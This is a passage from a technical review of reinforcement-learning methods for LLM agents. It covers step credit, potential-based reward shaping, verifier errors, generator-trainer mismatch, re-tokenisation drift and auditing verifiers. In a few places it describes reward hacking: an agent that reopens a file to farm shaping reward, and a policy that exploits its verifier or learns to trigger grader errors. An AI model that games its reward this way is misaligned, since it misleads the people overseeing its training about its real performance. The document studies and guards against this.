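For TRACE, most of the improvement came from outcome rewards. GRPO alone raised the 4B model's average from 13.4% to 29.5%, and step credit added another 4.5 points. The benefit of step credit also depended on the settings. On BrowseComp-Plus, one of the four benchmarks, the 4B model scored 30.0% with GRPO and 35.6% with TRACE's best settings, but only 28.9% with the longest look-ahead. These tests used single training runs and a benchmark that also appears in the main results, so they may overstate the benefit of the chosen settings.

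None of these comparisons measures how often training collapses. In the reported runs, TRACE learns faster than GRPO and levels off higher. Huo and colleagues found that their method increased the spread of step returns. They interpret this as better separation of useful and useless actions, but noisier credit would also increase the spread. CCPO's results are averages over three random seeds, whereas Zhang found repeated training runs in only nine of 27 papers on agents or multi-agent systems.

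The AppWorld agent showed that outcome rewards alone can also work on long tasks, so a fair comparison with step rewards would give both the same compute. According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed budget is better used for more attempts or for assigning credit more precisely.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0.3 each time it opens the faulty file. Opening the file four times earns 1.2, so the agent can earn more reward by reopening the file than by fixing the bug.

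*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. Tao and colleagues credit the idea to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The trainer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a reward for moving from s to s′:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0.3 while the faulty file is open and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. An agent earns 0.3 for opening the file and loses 0.3 for closing it, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. If the potential is also 0 once an attempt has ended, an agent that stops with the file open loses the 0.3 then.

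The added rewards over a whole attempt, discounted if the task uses discounting, then sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. For this to hold, the potential Φ must be fixed and depend only on the state, and the state must include everything relevant to what happens next.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. If GRPO used each attempt's total reward, shaping would add the same constant to every attempt in the group, and subtracting the mean would remove it. Shaping can help only when the trainer credits each step with the rewards that come after it. Without discounting, the added rewards from state s onwards sum to −Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline for that state, and a good potential reduces noise in the same way as a good critic.

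TRACE's credit doesn't meet the condition, despite looking similar, because the value doesn't return to zero at the end. An agent that finds the evidence and then answers wrongly keeps a positive total. EFCA's weights and KAT-Coder's partial rewards don't have this guarantee either. Such rewards can improve training, but they can also give a worse policy a higher reward, so only measuring true performance can show which has happened.

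### Why a wrong verdict survives

Methods that divide the outcome reward among steps also spread its errors to those steps. In the kitchen example, suppose the verifier wrongly rejects attempt A, so its return becomes 0. A's credit falls from +0.57 to −0.24, and B's rises from −0.65 to −0.24. C's rises from +0.08 to +0.49 because A no longer has a higher return. Training now favours C's detour, and the error recurs at every other state that these attempts share.

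TRACE adds the outcome advantage a second time, at a reduced weight, to the last three tool calls. With the published settings, those calls receive 1.20, 1.26 and 1.32 times the usual outcome advantage, so a wrong verdict affects them most.

If the reference answer is wrong, TRACE's step credits are wrong too, because they reward calls that make that answer more predictable. If the reference is right but the string match is too strict, the step credits can still be correct, but they are usually too small to outweigh the penalty for a rejected answer. In a group of eight attempts with two accepted, a wrongly rejected attempt gets an outcome advantage of −0.58. A call in that attempt that cuts the gap to a quarter of its size adds at most 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28, so training still discourages the call.

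EFCA can enlarge a false positive because it multiplies the undeserved return by 1.6 for steps with a positive message. KAT-Coder's critic learns from returns that include the wrong verdict and may also receive that verdict as an input. A process reward model trained on such verdicts can spread the error to other tasks. If lenient tests accept incomplete repairs, the model learns to score their steps highly, and may do so even on tasks whose tests would reject incomplete repairs.

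## How can reward errors be told apart from other causes of unstable training?

A falling reward curve doesn't identify its cause, because faults in the training software or a poor choice of algorithm can produce the same curve as verifier errors, even when every reward is correct. The KAT-Coder developers first blamed their algorithm for failures that often came from the sandbox. A team can just as easily blame its verifier for a fault in the algorithm.

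### Two programs, two probabilities

Most training systems generate attempts with one program and compute the update with another. Both programs load the same weights but order and round their arithmetic differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The trainer then learns from attempts by a slightly different policy from the one it is updating. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used.

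*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether this mismatch alone can ruin training. The researchers built a generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compared it with the widely used vLLM. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the training reward under vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. Under VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. The runs differed only in the generator, so reward errors can't explain the fall.

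The usual monitoring can also miss the mismatch. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated distance between the old and new policies stayed almost flat. Averages hide the mismatch because most tokens have nearly the same probability in the generator and the trainer. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the generator and only 0.01 in the trainer.

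One remedy is to multiply the token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the ratio is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, so the token has almost no effect on the update. But the ratio corrects only that token, and the rest of the attempt still follows from a choice the trainer's policy would rarely make. *LongCat-Next* found that other remedies delayed the instability by only a few steps, so it filtered out the affected data.

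Longer attempts are more likely to contain a severely mismatched token. If one token in 100,000 is severely mismatched, about 1% of 1,000-token answers contain one, compared with about 10% of attempts in which the agent writes 11,000 tokens, as on AppWorld.

### Re-tokenisation drift

Agent programs usually exchange text with the model, not tokens. Each turn, the program sends the whole history back, and the server splits it into tokens again. The same text can be split in several valid ways. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes "T" and "he" as separate tokens, and re-encoding turns them into the single token "The". The trainer then adjusts the probability of a token the model never generated. The software may also remove earlier reasoning or rewrite tool calls between turns (*Miles v0.1*, 2026).

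The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* found drift in about 40% of samples at roughly 200 turns. If turns are independent, a 0.26% chance of drift per turn is enough to produce that figure. The 40% figure doesn't measure how many tokens changed or how much damage the changes did.

Dong and Qin's measurements suggest that a high share of affected attempts can overstate the problem. When they re-encoded answers from four models, up to 5.2% of the answers changed, but at most 0.08% of the tokens did. To test training's sensitivity, they deliberately split about one token in 25, some 50 times the highest natural rate. This changed a single update 0.556 times as much as replacing the whole batch did. In longer training runs, the version that kept the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference included zero.

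These were single answers to mathematics questions, so drift may matter more for agents. *AT²PO* (2026) compares a search agent's training curves with and without the original tokens, and attributes the instability mainly to re-tokenisation. However large the harm, the fix is to save the token IDs when the model produces them and train on those. KAT-Coder's gateway does this by sending requests straight to the generator, bypassing the chat interface that would re-tokenise them.

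### Changing the algorithm while keeping the rewards

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and varied four parts of the algorithm: how it averages the loss over tokens, how it clips, how it calculates advantages, and whether it filters out groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. They used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and mathematics with tools. They had to stabilise the baseline before comparing algorithms. On ALFWorld, first training the model on its own best attempts added 20.7 points, a penalty for malformed output added 7.3, and a KL penalty added 18.1.

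The table shows success rates after training. For mathematics, it gives the share of AIME competition problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Change to GRPO | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 72.6% | 51.3% | 68.7% | 27.6% |
| Gradual clipping (SAPO) | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% | 45.0% |
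| Capped weights instead of clipping (CISPO) | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| Clipping by whole response (GSPO) | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 51.3% |
| Comparing matching states (GiGPO) | 81.1% | 56.6% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Adjusting advantages for uncertainty (EMPG) | 57.9% | 64.3% | 79.2% | not tested |
| Filtering uniform groups | 49.6% | 46.2% | 82.4% | 54.7% |
| Filtering with GiGPO | 60.6% | 76.8% | 86.2% | not tested |

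Training runs with SAPO and CISPO improved quickly on ALFWorld, then collapsed around step 130. Both methods restrict updates less than ordinary clipping does when a token's probability has already changed a lot. For example, if a failed attempt gets a negative advantage and its tokens are already 30% less likely than when the model wrote them, ordinary clipping with a 20% band stops pushing their probability down, but SAPO and CISPO continue. In the collapsing runs, such attempts suddenly accounted for much more of the policy's drift.

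Removing these attempts from the update prevented the collapse, and success on ALFWorld rose to 76.9% with SAPO and 78.9% with CISPO. A stronger KL penalty or larger update batches helped SAPO but made CISPO worse. GSPO prevents the problem by clipping according to the average change across a whole response.

Filtering out groups whose attempts all had the same outcome hurt GRPO on ALFWorld. Such groups normally provide no training signal, but here the format penalty lowered the reward for malformed attempts. When every attempt in a group fails but only some are malformed, the difference in reward still trains the model to write valid actions, and the filter discards these groups.

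The comparison gives one figure per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The collapses are too large for chance to explain. Because the grading was the same throughout, they show that an algorithm can ruin agent training without any change in the verifier. They also look different from reward hacking. The gradient grew sharply, valid actions became rarer and measured success fell, whereas a policy that exploits its verifier can keep a high training reward.

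### Separating the causes

Each cause calls for a different comparison.

| Suspected cause | Compare | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward errors | The verifier's verdicts and a stronger regrade of the same attempts | The verdicts differ |
| Environment faults | Failed attempts and the sandbox logs | Failures follow crashes, slow machines or lost connections |
| Generator and trainer mismatch | Both programs' probabilities for the same tokens, before an update | Large gaps on some tokens |
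| Re-tokenisation drift | Token IDs from the generator and those the trainer received | Any difference |
| Tolerant clipping | Tokens outside the clipping band, by sign of advantage | Those from failed attempts multiply before the fall |

A run may show more than one sign, because one fault can lead to another. For instance, a wrong reward might push the policy towards strange output, which then produces large gradients. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the decline and changing only the suspected cause gives stronger evidence than the logs alone.

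### Checking the verifier, in order

The cheapest checks come first, since a grader that fails them isn't worth an expensive audit.

1. **Grade the reference solution and an empty one.** The first should pass and the second should fail, under the same network, memory and time limits as in training. When Ding and colleagues did this for 120 SWE-bench Pro tasks with the network disabled, 113 passed both checks in all three runs. Four of the others exceeded the memory limit, two rejected the reference even with the packages it needed, and one rejected it only when those packages were missing.

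2. **Grade the same final state several times.** This should include a second machine and a rebuilt container image. In the re-execution study described earlier, about 1% of verdicts differed from the archived ones, while identical repeats on one machine almost never disagreed.

3. **Audit a sample of passes and failures by stronger means.** These could be a larger test suite, a more capable judge or an engineer. Auditing only passes can't find false negatives.

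4. **Compare the training reward with a trusted score on held-out tasks.** Ordinary overfitting can also widen the gap, so the team should regrade the training attempts too. The regrade should compare individual verdicts, because false positives and false negatives can cancel in an average.

5. **Repeat the audit late in training.** The policy may have learned to trigger errors that were rare at the start.

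A grader isn't necessarily safe for training just because few verdicts change in step 2. In Ding and colleagues' study, the changes never altered which agent version came out best, because the winner had solved 13 more tasks than the runner-up. But in GRPO, a single changed verdict can decide a group's whole update.

A small sample can also miss errors. In the study, disabling the network caused no rejections among 59 accepted patches that it could have affected. If no errors appear in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 5% for 59 cases, and lowering it to 3% takes 99 cases with no errors.

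### A worked audit

Suppose 30% of attempts pass. An audit of random samples finds that 7% of the passes are wrong and 12% of the failures are correct. For 1,000 attempts, this gives:

| Verdict | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 279 | 21 | 300 |
| Fail | 84 | 616 | 700 |
| Total | 363 | 637 | 1,000 |

The true success rate is 363 in 1,000, or about 36%, so the training reward understates it. The verifier rejects 84 of 363 correct attempts, a false-negative rate of 23%, and accepts 21 of 637 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 3%. J is therefore 1 − 0.23 − 0.03 = 0.74.

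Like Rajan's figures, the raw audit percentages are shares of passes and failures, not the verifier's error rates. Treating 7% and 12% as error rates would give a J of 0.81 and understate the false negative rate by half.

The same audit percentages can indicate the opposite fault at a different pass rate. If 80% of attempts passed, and the audit still found that 7% of passed attempts were wrong and 12% of failed attempts were correct, the false-positive rate would be 24% and the false-negative rate 3%. J would hardly change, at 0.73, but the verifier's main fault would be accepting wrong work.

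Audits from different stages of training can give different results even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose the policy's true success rate rises to 70%. A new audit would find that only 2% of the attempts the verifier passed were wrong, and that 36% of those it failed were correct. The verifier would seem to have become much stricter, although only the policy has changed.

Sampling error can be large too. If the 12% comes from 100 audited failures, its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%. This uncertainty alone means the false-negative rate could be anywhere from 15% to 33%, and J anywhere from 0.63 to 0.82. When most attempts fail, the best way to narrow these ranges is to audit more failures. The calculation also assumes that the auditor is right, so disputed cases need a second review.

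### Why a rising benchmark score isn't enough

A model can improve on a benchmark even when its reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's MATH-500 score rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. A random reward has a J of 0, so the theory of random noise predicts no systematic learning.

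The revised version of the paper attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so without clipping the average update would be zero. If clipping limits the rise in each token's probability to 20%, a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because that would require a probability of 108%. Training could then strengthen what the model already tends to do. Shao and colleagues give the example of writing Python-like code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

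Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. If those accuracies stayed the same, raising the share of responses with code to 90% would add only about eight percentage points to overall accuracy. The rest of the gain must come from higher accuracy within the two groups.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. It also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, where answers to the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. This gain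 may reflect better formatting.

A third explanation is that strong models improve more easily whatever the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite work that finds the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and reports gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting findings on whether random rewards help at all.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, taken from points five billion tokens apart in its original training, on identical saved answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 paired runs, the outcomes differed. The same answers were rewarded for both versions, so something in the model being trained must also affect the outcome.

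The gains mostly failed to transfer to other models or newer questions. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama and OLMo models generally stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the MATH-500 gain for Qwen and likewise found none for Llama.

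A team can test for this effect by training a copy with random rewards, as *Spurious Rewards* recommends. The control can be short, since most of the Qwen2.5-Math gains had begun within 50 steps. If the copy improves as much as the main run, the team can learn little about the verifier from the benchmark. As a baseline that needs no extra training, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which a trained model should at least beat.

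### What a training report should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for verifiers. With additions for agents, a useful report would give:

- the verifier's version and settings, including any judge model and prompt, and the separate grader used for the final evaluation
- the container image, network access, and time and memory limits during grading
- false-positive and false-negative rates, or J, with intervals, measured on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training
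- the size of each audit sample, how the team chose it, and who or what made the final judgment
- how many attempts the trainer excluded or retried, by cause and length
- a trusted score beside the training reward, for both the best and the final checkpoint
- results from several runs and more than one model family, with a random-reward control and a benchmark newer than the model
- the individual verdicts and grading code, so that others can repeat the audit
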